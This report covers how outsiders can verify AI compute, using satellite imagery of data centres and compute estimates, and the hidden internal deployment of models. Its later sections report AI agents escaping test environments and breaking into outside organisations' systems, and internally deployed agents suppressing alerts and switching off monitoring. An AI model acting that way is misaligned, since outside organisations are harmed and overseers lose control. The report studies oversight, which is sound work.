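Most of this work uses electro-optical imagery, photographs taken from orbit in visible and near-infrared light. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst can expect to recognise at 50 centimetres per pixel or finer, based mainly on large American sites. The table combines its descriptions with those in Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

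| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof | 10 m to notice it, 50 cm to examine it | Warehouses look similar, but have lorries and loading bays along their edges |
| Substation | Grey lot with transformers, steel frames and cables | 50 cm | May be indoors, as in the United Arab Emirates and China, or may serve a neighbour |
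| Gas turbines | Neat rows of large units with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm | Many sites have none, because their power comes from elsewhere |
| Backup generators | Rows of small, plain boxes beside the hall, without fans | 50 cm | Their capacity may be well below the site's peak demand |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large fans on top | 50 cm | Air-cooled condensers can look much the same |
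| Air-cooled chillers | Container-like boxes with many small fans | 30 cm or finer to count the fans | Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors |

The size of the fans explains the difference in the last two rows. A cooling tower at one Google site has fans 5.5 metres across, which is 11 pixels at a resolution of 50 centimetres. A chiller fan one metre across would be only two pixels across, too few to distinguish it reliably from the next fan. Neither kind of fan is visible in the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which have ten-metre resolution, but cleared land and new roofs are easy to see.

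Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment, generators and a substation, because no single feature identifies a data centre. Factories also have substations, and hospitals have backup generators.

### Watching construction at Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists divides data centre construction into eight stages: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, installation of cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning. A project usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. For a few months the building has a floor but no roof, and the layout of the foundations may show how many rows of computer racks it will hold. An analyst who learns about the site only after it opens can still look for that layout in archived satellite images.

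In October 2024, Khazna, the largest builder of data centres in the Middle East and North Africa, announced a 100-megawatt site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and said that work had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement supports this, showing a new perimeter and a dark strip of disturbed ground. A sharper image taken a month later showed that the strip was the start of a road.

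The company's next claim was less accurate. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but a picture from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground where the eastern end of the building would stand. That left very little time to finish both the foundations and the frame. Later pictures are stronger evidence, as they show the metal framework only nearing completion on 22 August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

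Khazna's schedule slipped too. The company first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for an initial phase. The first date was more than a year too early, and anyone with the satellite pictures could have seen by spring 2025 that it was unrealistic.

### Turbines and substations at Colossus

Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by the AI company xAI, shows how much analysts can learn from a site that is already running. It reportedly holds 200,000 AI chips. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones, and in July it won approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite picture from October showed 12.

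The photographs that revealed the 35 turbines came from a specially arranged aeroplane flight, which a foreign government could not repeat over a rival's territory. The Federation of American Scientists thinks a satellite image would have worked as well, and its own count of 12 turbines in satellite imagery supports that.

An analyst could make a first estimate of the site's power from its substations. In 2024 the local electricity company had marked two of them on a satellite picture, one with a capacity of 8 megawatts and the other, still to be built, with 150. A third substation later appeared that was about as large as the second, so an analyst could infer another 150 megawatts and a total of about 308. The electricity company eventually gave the total as 300. The estimate was close, but the analyst needed the company's labels to know how much power a substation of that size could deliver.

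Estimates of power capacity based on cooling equipment were much less precise. Epoch AI's method put Colossus at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with the published figure of about 300.

### From cooling fans to chips

Analysts count cooling units because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer comes out as heat. Owners have good reason to match the cooling to that heat, since too little risks overheating billions of dollars' worth of equipment and far too much wastes money. The number of cooling units therefore gives a rough idea of how much electricity the computers can use.

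Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, then counts the units and their fans. It has used the specifications of hundreds of products to model how much heat a unit can usually remove, given its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. For example, one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and the model estimates that together they can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit lists the flow of water through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

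The next two steps are divisions:

IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can use. The cooling overhead allows for the heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling units must also remove. Epoch AI calculates the capacity of the whole site by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others.

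Satellite photographs do not show which chips are inside a data centre. Epoch AI usually infers this from the owner's recent purchases, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. It then converts the chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total performance.

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were almost exactly right. In others it compared the model with a separate estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and the model gave between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. Epoch AI calculates that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor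 of 1.4 of the truth.

These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy a little, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the same reference cases. Misidentifying the equipment is a larger risk. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can each house tens of thousands of chips.

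Other documents help catch such mistakes. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Some estimates came from direct reports of the site's capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. An analyst studying a secretive country would have fewer cross-checks.

Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The interval is wide partly because the world total is an estimate based on chip sales. In November 2025 the database covered 15 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

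### From power to a training run

The same arithmetic gives a ceiling on the training a site could do. An H100 chip can draw up to 700 watts. Multiplying by 1.74, Epoch AI's usual factor for the rest of the server and the network, gives about 1,220 watts, and multiplying again by 1.2 for cooling and other losses gives about 1,460. A site with a total capacity of 300 megawatts, like Colossus, could therefore run about 205,000 chips, or about 176,000 if its cooling and other systems were less efficient, with a factor of 1.4. A round figure of 200,000 chips, or 1,500 watts per chip, is reasonable and matches what xAI and the Memphis electricity company have reported about Colossus.

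The size of a training run is then

number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time.

A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. An H100 can do about 1 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they reach only a share of this top speed, called utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

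This estimate assumes 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit ones. Using 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would double the estimate to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The lower estimate would still be right if the developer used 8-bit numbers but reached only 20 per cent of top speed. A monitor who wants a safe upper limit should use the higher estimate.

The next table carries Epoch AI's errors through the calculation.

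| Site power | How far the 300 MW estimate was off | H100-equivalents | 90-day run, 16-bit | 90-day run, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MW | Twice the true value | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 214 MW | 1.4 times the true value | 143,000 | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 8.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 300 MW | Correct | 200,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 420 MW | True value 1.4 times higher | 280,000 | 8.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
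| 600 MW | True value twice as high | 400,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

Whether errors of this size matter depends on the limit an agreement sets. Analysts who estimated a site at 300 megawatts could be sure it was under a limit of 1,000 megawatts, even in the worst case, but not under a limit of 400.

A mistake about the type of chip could be more serious than any in the table. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, that site had about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power in September 2026, or 1,190 watts each. Epoch AI projects that it will have 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or about 440 watts each, so each watt would support 2.7 times as much computing. At that efficiency, a 300-megawatt site could hold about 570,000 H100-equivalents, and from above it might look the same as one with less efficient chips.

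All these figures are upper limits. The owner may leave some of the chips idle, or use them to serve customers.

### What heat adds

A photograph can show that a chiller is in place but not how fast its fans are turning. Thermal infrared cameras record heat, so they may be able to show whether a finished site is operating. In December 2025, the British company SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres (SatVu, 2025). SatVu claims that temperature differences between the chillers, transformers and electrical yards show which parts of the site were active. A bitcoin mine is a fair stand-in for an AI data centre here because both turn large amounts of electricity into heat.

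SatVu advertised the image as "near-real-time", but the company had no satellite in orbit at the time. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported that HotSat-1 took the picture before its camera failed. SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026, with the same 3.5-metre resolution. At that resolution a large cooling tower covers only a few pixels, so an analyst might see that a row of equipment was warm but could not pick out a single fan.

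Estimating how many megawatts a site uses from a thermal image is harder. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that HotSat-2 records mid-wave infrared light. Scientists measure sea temperature by comparing two longer wavelengths to correct for water vapour in the air, but the satellites that can do this have much coarser resolution. A similar problem probably applies to buildings. Even an exact roof temperature would not reveal the site's power use, because most of the heat leaves in moving air or evaporated water. Comparisons are more promising, for example between two neighbouring halls or between the same hall in March and June.

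There is little independent evidence of what thermal satellite images can show about a data centre. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video to judge whether a data centre is running, but the video comes from drones, which fly much closer than satellites and need access to the area. The Federation of American Scientists says only that heat from walls, chillers and substations could be visible from orbit, and lists the subject for further research. No independent group appears to have compared thermal satellite images with a data centre's metered power use.

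### The sceptics' case

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, argued that satellite imagery has limited value for tracking the spread of AI computing. They said it was difficult to determine the number or type of chips, or the power consumption, from the images. The Federation of American Scientists, which summarises their argument, agrees that satellites cannot see chips inside a building, but says imagery can still confirm construction progress and visible equipment, and support broad estimates of capacity.

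Much of the argument still holds despite the reply. Analysts still cannot see which type of chip a site uses, and without knowing that they cannot get a reliable figure. On power, Epoch AI's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about large sites with visible cooling, at least about how much power such a site could use. Photographs reveal little about how much it is using at a given moment. The Federation of American Scientists is also not an entirely independent judge of Epoch AI's method, since the analyst who wrote its study had worked on the same database.

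### Finding a site nobody has announced

In both of the Federation of American Scientists' case studies, the analyst knew where to look. Satellite images of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before the announcement, show two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, none of which suggested a data centre. Even finished buildings may be too generic to recognise, and the Federation doubts that analysts can find large data centres from imagery alone.

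Epoch AI's experience is more encouraging, though it usually had a hint, which helps greatly when it narrows the search to one county. After reading that Amazon had built data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for a Meta site in Ohio.

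Searching a whole country would produce many false alarms. Suppose the country has 100,000 large, flat-roofed buildings, of which 200 are AI data centres, and a computer program classifies 99 per cent of buildings correctly. The program would flag 198 of the data centres along with 998 other buildings, so about five out of six alarms would be false. An intelligence agency could check the roughly 1,200 flagged buildings by hand, but a small research group might struggle. The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual, partly because developers would need many labelled pictures to train the program.

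Cost also affects private groups far more than governments. Commercial satellite images cost from about 15 dollars to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost at least about 144 million dollars. A major power could afford that, and has its own satellites anyway, but most research institutes could not.

As with missile silos, cloud cover is a smaller problem during construction, though some regions are cloudy for much of the year. Radar satellites can see through cloud, but the Federation of American Scientists lists their use on data centres as another subject for research.

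Small sites are harder to find than large ones. The Federation of American Scientists limits its method mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller data centres may occupy ordinary commercial or industrial buildings and lack distinctive equipment outside. But at 1,500 watts per chip, a 50-megawatt site could run about 33,000 H100-equivalents and complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, even with 16-bit numbers.

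The largest runs may stay well above that size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calculated that, if trends continued, the largest training run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Even at the efficiency projected for Omaha in 2028, this would require about 1.3 gigawatts. Satellites could easily photograph a single site of that size, but a developer might try to conceal the run by dividing it among many smaller sites.

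### When companies withhold their pictures

Private analysts can only use images that companies are willing to sell them. Planet, whose images had revealed the Chinese silo fields, began delaying new images of the Middle East in March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran. It held some back for four days at first, then extended the delay to two weeks and the area to all of Iran and the Gulf states. Vantor, another American imagery company, also restricted its images. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported that both companies said no government had ordered the restrictions.

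In April Planet went further and withheld its images of the area indefinitely, this time at the US government's request. Planet would release some pictures case by case if they were urgent or in the public interest, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that works on space security, said in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that this appeared to be the first time a company had withheld images of such a large region.

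Planet's restrictions on its satellite images covered the United Arab Emirates, where the Federation of American Scientists had followed the construction of Khazna's data centre at Ajman. The federation used images from Airbus and the European Space Agency, so Planet's restrictions alone would not have prevented the study. But they would have stopped a researcher who depended on Planet from checking Khazna's progress, even though they had nothing to do with data centres.

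Planet reopened access gradually. By July it had restored images of nearly 800 sites in Iran but still restricted most of the Middle East, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of BBC reporting. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) described access as only partially restored in late November. The US government did not need a legal order to get these restrictions because it is the satellite companies' largest customer, so its requests carry considerable weight.

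The restrictions probably did more to hinder public scrutiny than to keep information from Iran. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. One Chinese company, MizarVision, used AI to label American aircraft, fuel depots and radars in commercial images, including some from Western suppliers, and posted the results online. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reported that the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision and two other Chinese companies in May. The United States could not stop them from publishing.

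A government could make the same request to protect its own data centres. Rival powers would still have their own satellites, and perhaps foreign suppliers. The request would mainly affect journalists, researchers, countries without such satellites and any treaty body that bought its images from the companies that received the request. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, says the restrictions could impede the monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme, among other work. The House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts, which could give Washington more control over what they sell.

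## What happens inside AI companies that outsiders cannot see?

Analysts may locate a data centre and establish that it can draw 300 megawatts, enough for about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and still not know who uses it. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site can fail to reveal its users and how much of the site each one uses. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a particular site is often secret.

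This makes it hard to measure a single developer's computing power. If three developers each rent a third of the site, none of them can use it for a 90-day training run larger than about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of what the whole site could do with 16-bit numbers. If one developer rents the whole site and has the same contract at four similar sites, it has fifteen times as much computing power as each of those three. The building would look the same from above in both cases, so analysts could distinguish them only by seeing the contracts.

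### One building, many uses

Developers may use the same data centres to experiment on models, train them and serve them to customers, as Epoch AI notes. They can switch between these uses in software, without moving equipment. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calls the industry's future split between training and inference highly uncertain, though it sees evidence of a rough balance. Even from a reliable industry average, outsiders could infer little about a single site. If an agreement limited training runs to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, our 300-megawatt site could break the limit in 90 days by training on all its chips, but not on half of them.

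Power readings from inside the building might help a monitor classify a site's work, and they provide much more information than a satellite operator has. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think classifying the work from such readings would probably be difficult if a well-funded state were trying to deceive the monitor.

Military work is even harder to recognise, because a company can use the same model to summarise contracts for a law firm and intelligence reports for an air force. The difference is in the customer records and the text being summarised, which the company has good reason to protect.

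### Why compute is a poor guide to ability

Regulators and researchers often make a rough estimate of how capable, and so how risky, a model might be from the amount of compute used to train it. This is a reasonable first guess, since developers have repeatedly built better models by using more compute. But several other things also affect what a model can do, and outsiders can see hardly any of them.

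One is the quality of the algorithms. Engineers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every h years, then after t years it is

C = C₀ × 2^(−t/h),

where C₀ is the compute needed today. Take an ability that needs 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 90-day run at the 300-megawatt site. With an assumed halving time of one year, it would need 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP three years later. With a halving time of eight months, it would need 2.7 × 10²⁵. On the same type of chip, a developer could then do the work in 90 days with about 38 megawatts or about 13. Both are below the 50 to 100 megawatts at which the Federation of American Scientists' satellite method starts to work well.

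The halving time is hard to determine and can differ between companies. A better training method consists of code and know-how, so a developer can keep it secret until a competitor discovers it or an employee takes it to a new job. One company could therefore be a year or more ahead of another with identical data centres. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verifying any agreement on AI.

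Further training also makes a model more capable. Developers usually start with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, then use post-training to make it useful. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the computers adjust its numbers to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. A company can do this to a model it finished months ago, and an agreement that counted only pre-training would leave this work out of the declared total. Scher and Thiergart focused on pre-training in 2024, but accepted that a future agreement might have to cover post-training and inference as well.

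The third source of extra ability is longer reasoning at inference. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes roughly two operations for every number the model uses. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion numbers needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it spends a million tokens trying and checking approaches to a hard problem, it needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, the 300-megawatt site could produce 400,000 short answers a second or 400 long ones. Both would use about the same electricity, but the long answers might solve problems that the short ones could not.

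*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that longer reasoning can raise a model's effective abilities far beyond what its training compute suggests. It recommends that developers disclose what share of their internal inference runs on models used for sensitive internal work, so that outsiders can better estimate what those models can do. Longer reasoning still has limits, since a model may lack the knowledge a problem requires or fail to notice its own mistakes.

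A treaty that limited compute would have the same weakness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even if monitors could prove beyond doubt that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, governments would still need a separate analysis to decide whether that made it safe. Testing a model is the direct way to find out what it can do, but someone outside the company first has to know that the model exists.

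### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment means using a model for work inside the company that built it, before or without a public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development, when engineers are still building the model and it does no useful work yet. In practice the two overlap, because developers can learn what to improve in a model while it helps them with research.

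A company's staff may use a more powerful version of a model than its customers do. Developers add filters to public models and train them to refuse harmful requests. For research, they often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. They may also let an internal model read the company's private code, change experimental software or start training runs. A customer who tests the public version learns little about what the internal one could do with those permissions.

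Charnock and colleagues prefer a wider definition that counts any model performing privileged tasks inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can buy the same model. This makes sense for judging accidents, since a model with access to the training system can do damage whether or not it is on sale. The narrower definition matters more for a foreign intelligence agency, which can buy access to a public model and test it but may not even know the name of an unreleased one.

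Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for deception, explained in a 2025 report, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, why companies might keep their best models to themselves. Skilled researchers are an AI company's scarcest resource, so a model that can do part of their work speeds up the next model, which can do more of it. A company that keeps such a model private gets this benefit without showing competitors or regulators what it has. According to the summary in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, the most advanced systems will therefore exist first, "and maybe exclusively", behind closed doors. Apollo fears that a model with hidden aims could tamper with its successors, or that a small group could gain great power before anyone outside noticed. It wants governments to make rules before such secrecy becomes normal.

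The best models will almost certainly exist inside companies before they are released, because testing and preparing a release take time. Companies are less likely to keep their best models exclusively for internal use. Frontier developers need customers and investors to cover the cost of enormous numbers of chips, and a company that withheld its best model for long would lose sales to a competitor that did not. Withholding models could become worthwhile if AI became so useful for research that a few months' lead was worth more than the lost sales, and outsiders would have trouble telling when that had happened.

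### What became public in 2026, and when

The public learned about Anthropic's Mythos Preview before its release because the company chose to talk about it. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has said that staff used the model widely during the later stages of its development. The company also published detailed test results before releasing the model, including a large jump in its ability to attack computer systems.

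The public learned of OpenAI's experimental models through an accident. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at the company and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended, but OpenAI did not announce that its own agents were responsible until 21 July.

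*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites OpenAI's own statement that it discovered its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. If the company's staff did not know what their models were doing, even an honest declaration from them would have left it out.

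Anthropic's delay was longer. At the end of July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed tests and entered the systems of three outside organisations. One of the models was for internal use only. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so some of this information took about three months to come out.

Neither company would have had a victim to notify if its models had only written code or designed experiments. The incidents of 2026 are therefore probably a biased sample. They show what happens when an internal model reaches the outside world, but a model that only speeds up research leaves nothing for outsiders to find. Problems that stay within a company's systems become public only if the company reports them. For example, OpenAI said in October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and switch off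 monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### What companies say about AI that does AI research

Developers now talk openly about using AI to build AI, but they choose what to measure and do the measuring themselves. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI had written about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a later figure of over 80 per cent for merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's shared software. The share probably didn't fall, because the two figures seem to count different things, but outsiders cannot recalculate either one.

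Neither figure shows how much faster research is going. A long program may be routine, and a few lines that change how a model learns may take a researcher weeks. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has also said its staff became four times as productive on average when they used Mythos Preview. Research need not go four times as fast as a result. Suppose the gain applies to work that took 60 per cent of the time, and the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The total time falls to 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55 of what it was, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast.

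Kwon and Casper quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the company's goals of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It has also said its researchers used Codex, its programming system, to monitor and debug the training of later versions of Codex.

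These claims deserve some weight because employees, investors and courts could expose a flat lie. But a company raising money may want to seem further ahead than it is, and one that fears regulation may want to seem further behind. A foreign government cannot tell which motive is stronger in a particular announcement.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

Developers have no standard procedure for reporting on the models they use internally, according to Charnock and colleagues, who propose one. Under their proposal, companies would report how their internal models score on research tasks, how long the models work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. Companies already publish some of this information, mostly when they release a model.

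Some of the missing details would help competitors. A sudden shift of chips from customers to research might reveal a new training run long before the model went on sale. Competitors might then move more of their own chips to research, which would speed up the race that disclosure was supposed to make safer. A description of where AI fits into a company's research could also give rivals new ideas.

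Security is the other main reason, because a precise account of how a company monitors its models could help a thief, or a misbehaving model, avoid detection. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. A treaty monitor would want the commercially sensitive information.

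Charnock and colleagues think companies could solve most of these problems by publishing summaries, delaying sensitive details and showing the rest to regulators or auditors in confidence. They concede that companies could still withhold information to avoid embarrassment. A company that lets its models work for days without supervision may not want regulators to know. Their solution also helps domestic oversight much more than monitoring between states, because rival governments would see only the less informative public version.

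### Laws that require disclosure

Lawmakers have begun to require some of this information. The table lists the main arrangements and the voluntary evaluators discussed below. Kwon and Casper reviewed the laws as they stood in January 2026. The last column is inferred from who receives each document.

| Arrangement | Who receives the information | Unreleased models | What a foreign government would learn |
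|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | European regulators | Probably covered if a company uses them in the EU, but in less detail than released ones | The EU learns something about American companies; other governments see only what companies publish |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services; the public sees general safety plans and release reports | Covered by confidential quarterly summaries | The contents of the public documents |
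| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services; the public sees general safety plans and release reports | Covered by confidential quarterly summaries | The contents of the public documents |
| Whistleblower rules in SB 53 | The company, through an anonymous channel | Covered if the concern is a catastrophic risk | Nothing, unless the concern becomes public |
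| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, who publish reports | Covered where the company grants access | The published conclusions, with little of the evidence |

Under the EU's AI Act, a company "puts into service" an AI system when it supplies the system for its own use, so the Act probably covers systems deployed internally in the EU. The rules for the underlying general-purpose models, however, refer to "placing on the market". Kwon and Casper argue that these rules can also apply, citing a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) that treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system in service. No one has yet tested this reading. A developer that used a model only in its California offices could also argue that the use took place outside the EU.

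European regulators may learn almost nothing about what a model can do if the developer keeps it inside the company, even when EU rules cover the model. Developers that have signed the code of practice must write a detailed report, with test results and a description of the model's abilities, when they place a model on the market. For an internal model, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework, which describes its processes at a high level, though they would also hear about serious incidents.

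The two American state laws deal with internal use more directly. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and send a summary every quarter. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

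Regulators would find these summaries hard to check because developers do not have to include the test data behind them. Neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that triggers a review, and each company decides what counts as a substantial change to a model. Kwon and Casper describe a hypothetical company that assesses a model in January, then trains it a little more every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to report under the company's own criteria. The quarterly summary would describe the model's risk without the evidence a regulator would need to notice the change.

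A regulator often needs to know that a powerful model exists before it can demand information about it. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and the model itself, which is far deeper access than the state laws provide, but officials would have to know which company to ask. New York's law partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to register, though the register lists companies and not their internal models. The federal bill also punishes non-compliance by forbidding release, which would not deter a company that doesn't plan to release the model.

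Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data in real time. The comparison fairly shows how little AI regulators see, but nuclear inspection is less useful as a template for AI oversight. Nuclear inspectors know which machine they are watching, whereas a company can change or copy an AI model in an afternoon.

### California's attempt to find out more

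A government can use subpoenas to legally require a company on its territory to hand over evidence, but California's experience with OpenAI suggests that even these may work slowly. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, served a subpoena later that month and sued the company on 16 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

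State lawyers accuse OpenAI of obstructing their inquiries and describe its response to the subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and engaged constructively with the attorney general. It also complained that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI developer has found.

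Both accounts could be partly true. A company can publish a lot about an incident and still withhold the records an investigator would need to check its version. Either way, about two months after opening an investigation, the government of OpenAI's home state did not believe it had a full picture. A foreign government without subpoena powers could expect to get less information.

### Employees who speak up

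Employees know things that no summary contains, and California has tried to make it safer for them to come forward. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns and to give the employee who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation. The protections apply to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which includes safety researchers but may leave out an engineer who happens to see something alarming. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protections in New York's law.

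To report a problem, an employee must recognise it, understand why it matters to a regulator and accept a risk to their career. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

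Outsiders cannot tell from these statements why OpenAI dismissed the employees. The dismissals may still discourage others from talking, because the possibility of being dismissed can be enough to deter them. The channel that SB 53 requires is internal, so it does not give anyone the right to brief an outside evaluator.

### Evaluators inside the building

For years, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this could not have caught the problem behind the July Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testers who see only the finished model also learn little about the company's safeguards, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo would gain work if companies embedded outside evaluators, as it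 recommends, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

Charnock and colleagues give an example of what closer access can achieve. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. He could not have done this with the public version of a model.

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same. Leading developers then signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

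OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing a safety agreement with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what evaluators may see, depending on their task: source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models.

- Apollo has access to selected models, some of them unreleased. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, including during internal deployment.
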